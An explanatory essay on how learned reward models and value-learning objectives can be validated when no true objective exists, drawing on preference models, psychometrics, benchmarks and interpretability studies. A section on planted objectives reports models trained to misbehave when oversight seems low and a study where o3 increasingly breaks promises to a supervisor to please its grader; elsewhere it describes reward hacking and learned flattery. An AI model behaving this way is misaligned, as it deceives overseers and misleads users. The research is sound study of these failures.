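# Validating value learning when there is no true objective to check against

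## What a learned objective is and why there is nothing to check it against

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from evidence such as the choices they make or the answers they prefer, and to put the result into a form that an AI system can pursue. The result is a *learned objective*, a function that scores outcomes or answers by how much people are thought to want them. Engineers use value learning because objectives written by hand go wrong even in simple settings. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a system trained to maximise points never finished the course, because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). For a task like giving advice, hardly anybody would know how to begin writing an objective by hand.

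A learned objective can also be wrong. The obvious way to check is to compare it with a *reference objective*, a true objective known independently (machine-learning researchers usually say "ground truth"). This is easy in a simulation, where the researcher writes the true reward function, hides it from the learning algorithm, and afterwards compares it with the learned one. With real people, nobody has the true function. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, devised a way to measure the distance between two reward functions, but they remark that comparison with the true one is rarely possible outside benchmarks. Anyone who wants to rely on a learned objective therefore has to argue for it from indirect evidence, much as a psychologist has to argue that a questionnaire measures anxiety.

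### Learning from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The resulting behaviour is its *policy*. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy that somebody already follows and looks for a reward function which that policy would serve. Ng and Russell (2000) gave some of the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and usually a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The observer knows everything except the rewards. The observer can work out which policies would collect the most reward under any candidate reward function, and keeps the candidate if the observed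 policy is among them.

People rarely act optimally, so later methods relaxed the requirement that they do. These methods commonly assume that a person picks a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, which makes small mistakes frequent and large ones rare. The algorithm then searches for the rewards that make the observed actions most probable. Like the earlier methods, it depends on an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions.

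### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations suit tasks that people do well but have trouble describing, such as driving. For written work, it is usually easier to ask people which of two answers they prefer.

Suppose a company offers an assistant to people with debts. One user writes that she can't make the minimum payment on her credit card and wants to take out a payday loan to cover it. Answer A warns her that the loan will probably deepen her debt, lists what she can ask the card company for, and refers her to a free debt counsellor. Answer B praises her for taking charge and explains how to apply for the loan. Raters choose between the two answers, and the company uses many thousands of such choices to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. The number is meant to measure how useful the answer is to someone in debt. But raters,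 like other people, enjoy being told that their plans are good, so the number may measure flattery instead.

To connect the numbers with the choices, engineers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores. Then

P(a rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(B) − r(A).

Suppose the debt model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 2.0. The difference is 0.8, and the formula predicts that 69 percent of raters will choose B. Training penalises each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose B and 1.17 if the rater chose A. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over all comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this in full.

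Next the company trains the assistant. A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the debt model gives flattery high scores, the assistant learns to flatter. The usual target is the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before this step. Lambert explains that a restraint like this is needed because the score is at best a proxy for what people want, and a model trained too hard on a proxy gets worse at the real task.

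### What exactly is missing

The company has no reference objective for its debt model, but it could lack one for quite different reasons.

Perhaps the true objective exists but is hidden. The woman with the credit card may know exactly what she wants, such as clearing the card by December without selling her car, and have told nobody. Somebody could in principle state the objective, and simulations imitate this case.

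Or her wants may be settled, but the company can only infer them from signs that other things also affect. A rater in a hurry, for example, picks the friendlier answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method assumes a stable target preference and treats disagreement among raters as noise around it. Averaging removes errors that fall evenly on both sides of that preference, but it doesn't remove an error that always leans towards the friendlier answer.

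Finally, there may be no single objective to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as actionable. A score fitted to all their ratings may not describe what any of them wants. Some people's ratings also change from one day to the next, and philosophers dispute whether there is a fact about a person's values at all. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) observes that most statistical work on the Bradley-Terry model assumes true scores exist and shows how to recover them.

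That assumption can be tested in part. If one set of scores underlies the votes, the differences between scores must add up, so if B leads A by 0.5 and C leads B by 0.5, C must lead A by 1.0. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) checked this on 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. No set of scores could account for about 4.2 percent of the variation in the votes. Chance alone would have produced 2.5 percent on average, and 4.2 percent or more less than once in a hundred times. So a single score for each model does not describe this crowd's votes exactly. The misfit is small, though, and the votes mix many visitors and questions, so each visitor's own votes might still be consistent.

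When raters interpret the question differently, more data will not help until someone decides which interpretation the score should capture. A developer who assumes the truth is merely hidden will collect more data anyway.

### Why more data of the same kind cannot settle it

More comparisons give a sharper estimate of how often people choose B over A. They do not reveal why people choose it.

The least troublesome gap is that the scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the difference at 0.8 and the prediction at 69 percent. The debt model can therefore rank two answers to a question, but its scores do not show whether either is good enough to send. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that the scale of the scores becomes arbitrary too if training also estimates how much raters' opinions of each answer vary. As a remedy,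 it proposes using a different kind of data, judgments of single answers against fixed thresholds.

Whether such a gap does harm depends on the use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for this. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that would have produced the same data, even an infinite amount of it, lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, adding a constant to every score is harmless when the scores are used to choose the best of several answers, because the same answer still scores highest.

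Flattery does not pass. Xing models a rater's choice with three quantities: the real difference in value between the answers, the attention that the rater gives to that difference, and a default pull that has nothing to do with value. The difference in score that the votes support is attention times real difference, plus the pull. Three stories about the debt example, with invented numbers, then end in the same place:

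| Story | Usefulness of B minus usefulness of A | Attention | Pull of flattery towards B | Resulting difference in score | Raters choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is more useful | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |
| A is more useful, B flatters | −1.0 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 69% |
| A is far more useful, few raters notice | −4.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 69% |

With a million more votes on this pair, we would know the 69 percent figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but all three explanations would still fit. If flattery adds a fixed amount to an answer's appeal, whatever the competing answer, the Bradley-Terry model includes that amount in the answer's score and fits the votes no worse, so the fit doesn't reveal the problem. Xing proves that neither a larger network nor a prior belief about rewards can by itself separate the three quantities. Methods that train the assistant directly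 on comparisons, without a separate reward model, use the same formula and so have the same problem.

Uneven attention can also spoil a ranking, even without flattery. In an example of Xing's, item A is truly best, B second and C last, and the majority judges every pair correctly. A is preferred to B by 60 percent and to C by 60 percent, while B is preferred to C by 88 percent because C's faults are glaring next to B. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted scores rank the items by total wins. With 100 votes per pair, A wins 120 of its 200 votes and B wins 128, so B ranks first.

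Learning from behaviour has the same problem, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy. For any given policy, a large set of reward functions makes it optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always in the set, because every policy then earns the same reward. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This is a sensible way to pick one candidate, but it adds no evidence that the candidate is true.

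Some of the remaining candidates agree with the truth only while circumstances stay the same. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three outcomes that can be adapted to debt. Suppose the woman ranks a repayment plan first, doing nothing second and a payday loan last, but the learned objective reverses the last two. An assistant trained on it steers her to the repayment plan, so the error doesn't show. If the card company then stops offering plans, the assistant recommends the loan, which she ranks last.

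Watching people in more varied circumstances would expose this error. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, provided that the people observed choose in a particular, known, partly random way. The proviso carries a lot of weight. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens without it. They describe a person by a pair, a reward function R and a "planner" p, which is a rule for turning any reward function into a policy. Every bias and every lapse of memory sits in the planner. Now define the opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Hand this planner the reversed reward −R, and the two reversals cancel:

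(−p)(−R) = p(R).

A rational agent who wants to be free of debt makes the same payments on the same days as a perfectly anti-rational agent who wants to be deep in debt and always fails. This is true in every environment, so observing them in more environments doesn't help tell them apart.

Simplicity does not rule out the anti-rational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. On that measure, the anti-rational agent is about as simple as the rational one, since two minus signs turn one into the other. Some absurd accounts are simpler still, such as one that gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever she does, so that she never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that an account of a real person's biases would have to be much longer. The length of a program also depends on the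 language it is written in, but the reversal argument needs only a language in which adding minus signs takes little code.

Comparisons have the same symmetry when nobody knows which raters to trust. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each rater a trust weight, which is negative for someone who tends to pick the worse answer. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every weight leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Which version training produces depends on how the programmer initialises the reward.

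Nobody believes in the anti-rational debtor, and people read one another's wants tolerably well. Armstrong and Mindermann grant this. They conclude that people bring shared assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour, which they call "normative assumptions", and that these do not come from observation alone. Milder cases cause the practical trouble. A woman who takes a payday loan may value cash today above more cash next month, or she may have misread the interest rate. She acts the same way in both cases, but an assistant meant to serve her should do opposite things.

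### Construct, reliability, validity

Psychologists and educational testers have the same problem, since nobody can look up a person's true anxiety or reading ability. Their vocabulary fits the debt model well.

A *construct* is a quality, such as usefulness to someone in debt, that people can't observe directly and must measure through its signs. *Reliability* is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated under equivalent conditions. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a measure as the intended construct, for a stated use. A reward model that gives the same answer the same score every time is reliable in that narrow sense, but its scores may measure flattery rather than usefulness.

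The qualifier "for a stated use" is needed because scores that suit one use may not suit another. A debt counsellor who reads every draft before it goes out could reasonably use the scores to sort the drafts, but that doesn't mean the company should train an assistant to maximise them. For this reason, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations, rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". It also distinguishes two ways a measure can miss its construct. The measure can leave out part of the construct, as when the debt score rewards correct sums about interest but ignores whether a frightened person could act on the advice. It can also be affected by things outside the construct, such as length or flattery.

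The 2014 edition of the *Standards* lists five kinds of evidence:

- Test content: whether the material covers the construct, so that the questions put to raters include rent arrears and bankruptcy as well as credit cards.
- Response processes: whether the raters, when they chose, were in fact weighing usefulness.
- Internal structure: whether the parts of the measure relate to one another as the account of the construct implies.
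- Relations to other variables: whether scores agree with other measures of the same construct (*convergent* evidence), keep apart from measures of different ones (*discriminant* evidence), and predict outcomes that they ought to predict.
- Consequences: whether using the scores brings the promised benefit, and whether any harm traces back to a fault in the measure.

The *Standards* treats all five as parts of one argument, in which strong support for one claim does not make up for missing support for another.

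Evidence about response processes, such as how long people take to answer, can supply information that their choices leave out. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars lay closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so it was known how much closer one bar was than the other. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of this gap (0.0001 bits). The response time carried 0.035 bits, which is still little but hundreds of times more. People took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the widest gaps. Judging angles is very different from judging advice, but a company that recorded how long its raters took would have some evidence about whether a near-even vote meant two equally good answers or a difference that was hard to see.

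Of the five kinds, predicting an outcome looks most like a check against the truth, but the company would first have to show that the outcome was what its users wanted most. It might follow them for two years and see whether those who got high-scoring answers later cleared their debts. Some will have done so by skipping meals, so repayment alone wouldn't show that they got what they wanted most.

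## How learned objectives are evaluated now

Developers mostly check learned objectives in four ways. They test the learning method on problems where the true objective is known, watch how a system trained on the learned objective behaves, count how many human choices the objective predicts, or inspect the objective and judge whether it makes sense. The debt company could do all four and still not know whether its reward model measures usefulness or flattery.

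### Simulated users

The cleanest test is a simulation. A program called the simulated user takes the place of people and chooses between pairs of behaviours according to a reward function the researcher wrote.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested a reward-learning method on three tasks: setting pandemic lockdown rules, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. They ranked 500 recorded runs by the learned reward and again by the true one, then computed Kendall's correlation between the two rankings. This is the share of pairs of runs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For example, four runs make six pairs, so if the rankings agree on five of them, the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The runs came from policies being trained on the true reward, so the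 researchers needed the true reward to produce the runs as well as to rank them.

Tests with simulated users are easy to repeat, and a method that fails them is unlikely to do better with real people. But success shows only that the method works when people choose the way the simulated users do. In one version of their test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had the simulated users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the algorithm learned by assuming the same formula. They acknowledge that this assumption is limiting.

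*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two leading algorithms on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, using simulated users with different faults. The baseline user always picks the clip with the higher true reward, and each of the others has one fault. One picks the wrong clip 10 percent of the time. Another chooses partly at random, so it often gets close calls wrong. A short-sighted user multiplies the weight of each moment by 0.9 for every step before the end of the clip, so a moment ten steps before the end counts for only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of its real value. Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly when some were wrong.

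These are still faults that somebody thought of and could write down. To simulate a rater who is swayed by flattery, a programmer has to decide how much flattery affects the ratings, and the debt company doesn't know this.

A few studies ran the same task with simulated and real raters. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained simulated robots, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as feedback from the true reward to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was one task where human feedback did clearly better, apparently because the raters had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright, which helped the robot learn.

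Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found larger gaps. They trained agents on nine video games without showing the agents the score, using up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Human and simulated raters gave similar results in most games, but human raters gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method worked only with simulated labels, partly because the game is very sensitive to labelling errors. The human rater also marked the agent down for dying, which the game score does not do.

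The rater's idea of playing well therefore differed from what the game score measured. A reward model that had learned the rater's view perfectly would still have looked wrong when checked against the score. Even in a video game, the "true" objective was only the measure the researchers had available.

### Planted objectives

Researchers can train a language model to pursue an objective they have chosen, then check whether a test finds it. They call such a model a model organism. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five, built on an open model with 8 billion parameters. One recommends a tempting short-term option over a clearly better long-term one, and another endorses flawed arguments. Each misbehaves only when its standing instructions suggest that oversight is low. Each also has a control model, trained on the same questions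 but with only good answers, to show whether a test raises false alarms.

Planting matters most when different aims produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it expects its grader, the process that scores its answers, to reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want, so Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The more the two copies differ in behaviour, the more the model is following the grader.

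One study first checked its method on models with known, planted targets, then applied it to OpenAI's o3 at two points in a training run that included no safety training. In the test task, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. The earlier version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The check on known targets is a good reason to interpret the growing gap as a change in what the model pursues, but o3 may still differ from the models with planted targets in some way that matters.

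In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to buy a car, and trained the same rules into the same base model by another method. The published models scored only 86 percent as high as the base model on conversation, and 47 percent as high on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining recovered much of the loss. It also affected how well the logit lens, an inspection tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, could recover the hidden rule. The tool improved most on the models whose general abilities had improved most.

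In a second collection of 19 models, the tool's success had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a test of general knowledge. In these models, damage from planting the behaviour made it harder to find. Planting can also make the behaviour too easy to find, because some training methods leave telltale traces in the network's internal activity. A detection rate measured on planted objectives therefore depends partly on the planting method. An assistant that learned to flatter users from thousands of ordinary ratings may represent that tendency quite differently from a model in which it was planted.

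The debt company can use a test that meets this requirement to learn what its assistant pursues, but the company still has to find out whether people want that.

### Watching the trained policy

The company could also train the assistant and have debt counsellors read its answers. This is the most natural check, since users will see those answers, and it sometimes works well. In the Atari experiments, agents found loopholes in the learned reward, but as long as people kept labelling new clips, they could mark down the exploits as they appeared. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward then rose while the game score collapsed.

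The cause of bad behaviour is hard to diagnose. Gleave and colleagues point out that the learned reward may fail to reflect what people want, or training may have failed to maximise a perfectly good reward. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes when the labels come from people: the reward model doesn't fit the labels, the agent doesn't maximise the learned reward, the rater makes mistakes, or the rater wants something other than the true reward. They could begin to separate these causes because they could plot the learned reward against the game score.

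In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) show how much the true reward helps in evaluating a learned one. They trained reward models directly on the true rewards in Atari games, which is much easier than learning from people's choices, and then trained agents on the learned rewards. In Breakout, an agent trained this way scored 142. Either a bad reward or a bad training run could explain that score. But an agent trained with the same method on the true reward scored 360, so the method could produce a much higher score, and the learned reward was either wrong or harder to learn from. The debt company can't make this comparison because it has no true reward to train an agent on.

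When the assistant gives a bad answer, a counsellor can write a better one, and the company can score both with the reward model. If the bad answer scores higher, the reward model is wrong about that pair. If the better answer scores higher, the fault lies in the assistant's training, perhaps in the penalty for drifting from the original model. This method depends on the counsellor being right, and it checks only one pair at a time.

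Good behaviour is also weak evidence that a learned objective is correct. The objective that wrongly ranked payday loans above doing nothing gave excellent advice as long as repayment plans were available. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, add that finding out how a reward will work in new circumstances would require listing those circumstances and training a policy for each, which is usually impractical even when the list is known.

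### Held-out accuracy

The company can check a reward model's predictions without training a policy. It sets aside some of its human comparisons before training the reward model, then counts how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that the rater chose. This percentage, called the *held-out accuracy*, shows whether the model has learned a pattern that extends to new comparisons or has only memorised the ones it was trained on.

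If raters favor flattering answers, though, the most accurate reward model will also score those answers higher. Suppose the company sets aside 1,000 comparisons. In 800 of them, the more useful answer is also the more flattering one, and raters choose it 80 percent of the time. In the other 200, the more useful answer is the less flattering one, as in the payday-loan example, and raters choose the flattering answer 69 percent of the time. A reward model that always scores the more flattering answer higher predicts 640 + 138 = 778 choices correctly. One that always scores the more useful answer higher predicts 640 + 62 = 702. The company would pick the first model because its accuracy is 7.6 percentage points higher.

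Held-out accuracy also counts every error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors are harmless when a policy is trained on the reward, and that some help. Versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each error is usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### RewardBench 2

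Benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same questions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of which are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. The researchers checked the prompts against twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap, so a high correlation between benchmark scores and scores on those tests can't come from shared questions.

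For most prompts the reward model scores four answers, of which one is right, and gets a point if the right one scores highest. Guessing therefore earns 25 percent, where a choice between two answers would earn 50. The prompts fall into six groups, and the way of deciding which answer is right differs from group to group:

| Group | Prompts | How the makers settled which answer is right |
|---|---|---|
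| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a rule such as "answer without the letter u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria, then a check by hand |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Written and checked by hand |

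The ties group covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six group scores, so each of the 102 ties prompts counts nearly five times as much as each of the 495 focus prompts.

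Malik and colleagues chose questions with right answers because human preferences are subjective. This avoids rewarding a model for sharing the raters' weakness for flattery. In the safety group, they left out subjective matters and questions that don't give enough detail, since people disagree about how a model should respond to them. Many questions from people in debt are of this kind. A high score on RewardBench 2 is evidence that a reward model can recognise a false statement or a wrong sum, which the debt model needs to do, but it is little evidence that the model can tell whether advice suits the person asking.

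Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark's scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. One common use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had a fairly weak language model write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They chose a weak language model because a stronger one got so many of its 16 answers right that the choice among them hardly mattered.

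The other use is training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and averaged the results over nine tests. Before this training the language model scored 54.1. Four of the 17 show the pattern:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
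| Built on Tulu 8B, two data sets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu 8B, three passes through the data at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu 8B, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the best benchmark score was also the best at picking answers, yet training on it achieved almost nothing. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model having been built from a different language model than the one being trained, the kind of mismatch that did the most damage. Reward models whose own training prompts differed from those used in PPO also gave worse results. The nine matched reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but the language models trained on them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, so a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better trained model. The published figures for 14 reward models, excluding three that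 were deliberately bad, give a correlation of about −0.7 between benchmark score and training result. That number depends heavily on how many mismatched models the researchers chose to include, but it shows that a developer who simply picks the reward model with the highest score could get a very poor result.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good training. The bottom row of the table supports the claim that it is necessary, since the benchmark easily detected a reward model trained on reversed preferences.

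Other studies mostly show the same split between sampling and training. For language models that call software tools, *ToolRM* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between scores on its benchmark and performance with best-of-32 sampling. Benchmark accuracy is a weaker predictor of how well trained models perform. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between the two across three benchmarks. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which used 17 reward models for training, accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than a tenth of the variation in results.

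One plausible reason is that best-of-N sampling resembles the benchmark, since in both the reward model chooses among a few finished answers. Training, by contrast, pushes the language model toward whatever scores highest, including kinds of answer that no benchmark contains. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, found that with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model learned to raise its score mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable.

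Better benchmarks may narrow the gap. *R-Align* also judged the reasons its reward models gave for their choices, and on one data set this measure correlated at 0.95 with the results of training. The benchmark proposed in the study of cultural awareness explained over 60 percent of the variation. But the people who reported these results had also designed the measures. The level of agreement also depends on the statistic used. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports agreement with PPO training results of 0.93 on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking, but only 0.37 on an ordinary rank correlation.

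"Results" here usually means scores on further tests. Six of the seven tests that Malik and colleagues used for best-of-N sampling have answers that a program can check, such as sums and working code. A correlation with scores on these tests is good evidence that a reward model helps with sums and code. The debt company would need results that show whether people got useful advice, and if it had those, it would have little need for the benchmark.

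### Looking inside the reward model

A developer can examine what the scores depend on instead of counting predictions. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive. A developer can make one by calculating how much a slight change to each pixel would change the reward, or by blurring one region at a time and recording how much the reward changes. Michaud and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply such methods to learned rewards, also used handmade inputs to test what they inferred from the maps.

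Michaud and colleagues' simplest case is a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise, and the learned reward matched it closely. But the true rule needs the picture from before the move, which shows where the goal was, and the saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the picture from after the move. They guessed that the learned reward was 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 if none was. The two rules agree when there is only one goal, because the agent hides it by covering it. When they erased the goal from the picture, the learned reward was close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, it was near 0 even though the agent had just reached the first.

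Measuring held-out accuracy would not have revealed that the learned reward followed the wrong rule, because the two rules agree on every ordinary move. Watching the agent would not have revealed it either, because even in a grid with two goals, an agent trained on the wrong rule did almost as well as one trained on the right rule. The learned reward was near 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, which still led the agent to the goals. In a grid with an object that destroys the goals, the agent trained on the wrong rule would presumably have moved directly to that object.

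The maps also showed that a reward model for the game Seaquest relied mostly on the score display. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the predicted rewards became much noisier. An agent trained on them still did better than random play, scoring 540 against 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. The map correctly identified what the predicted reward depended on, but not how much harm that dependence would do. The size of a change in a reward model's outputs is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour the same, while swapping the order of the two best outcomes may barely alter the outputs but completely change the behaviour. Michaud and colleagues warn that a clean map can give a false sense of security.

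Jenner and Gleave tried to make rewards easier to read before anybody looks at them. They add a term to the reward for each step from a state s to the next state s′:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ gives every state a number of the researcher's choosing. Over a whole run, each state's number enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. Only the number for the starting state remains, and the agent has no influence over that, so the best behaviour doesn't change. A program can then look for the Φ that makes the reward simplest. This worked very well on rewards that the researchers had complicated by hand. Rewards learned from simulated comparisons in a grid stayed noisy and hard to read, probably because they contained real errors.

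Reward models for text are much larger and are studied with different tools. *reward-lens* (2026) traces a score back to the components of the network that contributed most. In the two reward models examined, the last layer was among the top ten contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs of answers, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety or correctness. This shows where in the network the score is calculated, but not which features of the answers it depends on.

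*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) goes further and splits the score into features that people can read and name, though the names also need checking. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) extracted features from high-scoring and low-scoring solutions that looked like signs of good and bad reasoning. But a simple method that only counted words could tell the two groups apart fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. Similarly, a feature labelled "empathy" in the debt model might actually track praise.

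### The Twitter study

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) is the most thorough attempt to judge an objective by whether it makes sense. It studies the notifications Twitter sent to recommend tweets to users. Platforms usually choose such items by adding up weighted clicks, replies and other actions, but people also click on something to find out what it is, or reply because it made them angry. The paper treats value as what psychologists call a construct, something that can't be observed directly and has to be inferred. In its model, each notification has a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. The objective is the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did.

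Nobody observes V, so something has to tie it to the data. Milli and colleagues used the "See less often" button, and assumed that a user who presses it never values the notification. They call an action that plays this part an *anchor*. They then drew a network of arrows to show which actions depend on which. For example, a user has to click on a notification or open it before replying to the tweet. Value has an arrow to every action except seeing the notification in the app's notifications tab. The calculation rests on three assumptions about the anchor:

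- Pressing the button carries information about value, whatever else the user did.
- No other action depends on the button, which is usually the last thing a user touches.
- Once a user has pressed it, knowing whether they clicked or opened the notification first adds nothing about its value.

Milli and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, the observed actions exactly determine the probability that a user values a notification, provided that the researcher supplies two more quantities. The first is the overall share of notifications that users value. Milli and colleagues set this at one half and argue that the choice matters little because it only rescales the result. The second is how often users click on or open notifications that they value and ones that they don't. To estimate this, the team compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, and assumed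 that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users and checked what the *Standards* call internal structure. They expected every action except opting out of notifications to raise the probability of value above 0.5, and some actions, such as favouriting a tweet, to raise it more than a click does.

The first version treated all actions as independent once value is known, and it produced negative probabilities for most actions. The second version included the arrows for actions that require a click or an opening first. Its probabilities were mostly valid, but a click lowered the probability of value to 0.316. Milli and colleagues found that people often click on a notification or open it before pressing "See less often", probably to see what it is. They added arrows from Click and Open to the button, and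 the probability of value given a click rose to 0.652.

A simplified calculation, with click rates invented to reproduce the published figures, shows why the arrows matter. Suppose Twitter sends 10,000 notifications, and users value 5,000 of them and click on 1,000. How many of the 1,000 clicks were on notifications that users didn't value?

Without the arrows, the model uses the click rate of people who pressed the button as the click rate on all unvalued notifications, because those people valued nothing. If that rate was 13.68 percent, then 684 clicks fell on the 5,000 unvalued notifications and 316 on valued ones, so the probability of value after a click is 316/1,000 = 0.316. But people who press the button have often clicked first to see what they were rejecting, so their click rate is too high. With the arrows, the model takes the rate from the random notifications instead. If that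 rate was 6.96 percent, then 348 clicks fell on unvalued notifications and 652 on valued ones, so the probability is 0.652.

The final model met all the expectations. A reply raised the probability of value to 0.932, a favourite to 0.949 and a retweet to 0.956. In the model, spending a long time in the app was also strong evidence of value after a user had opened a notification from the phone's home screen (0.906), but not after a click inside the app (0.641), where the user had already been active.

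This example shows why such checks are useful. Without new data or a trained policy, the check revealed that the model would have counted a click as a sign of dislike, and it led the researchers to a fact about how people use the button. Papers on recommendation usually report more clicks or longer visits, but those results could not have done this, because the purpose was to measure something other than engagement.

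Milli and colleagues revised the model until it matched what they expected, so the match is much weaker evidence than it would have been at the first attempt. They did have a good reason to add the new arrows, because people do click before they press the button. The finding about time in the app was not on their list of expectations, but they explained it after seeing it, and somebody could probably have explained the opposite result too.

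The final check was also quite easy for clicks to pass. In the simplified calculation, the probability is above 0.5 whenever people click on random notifications less often than on other notifications. Milli and colleagues warn that an algorithm tuned to attract clicks could produce this difference without offering anything more valuable.

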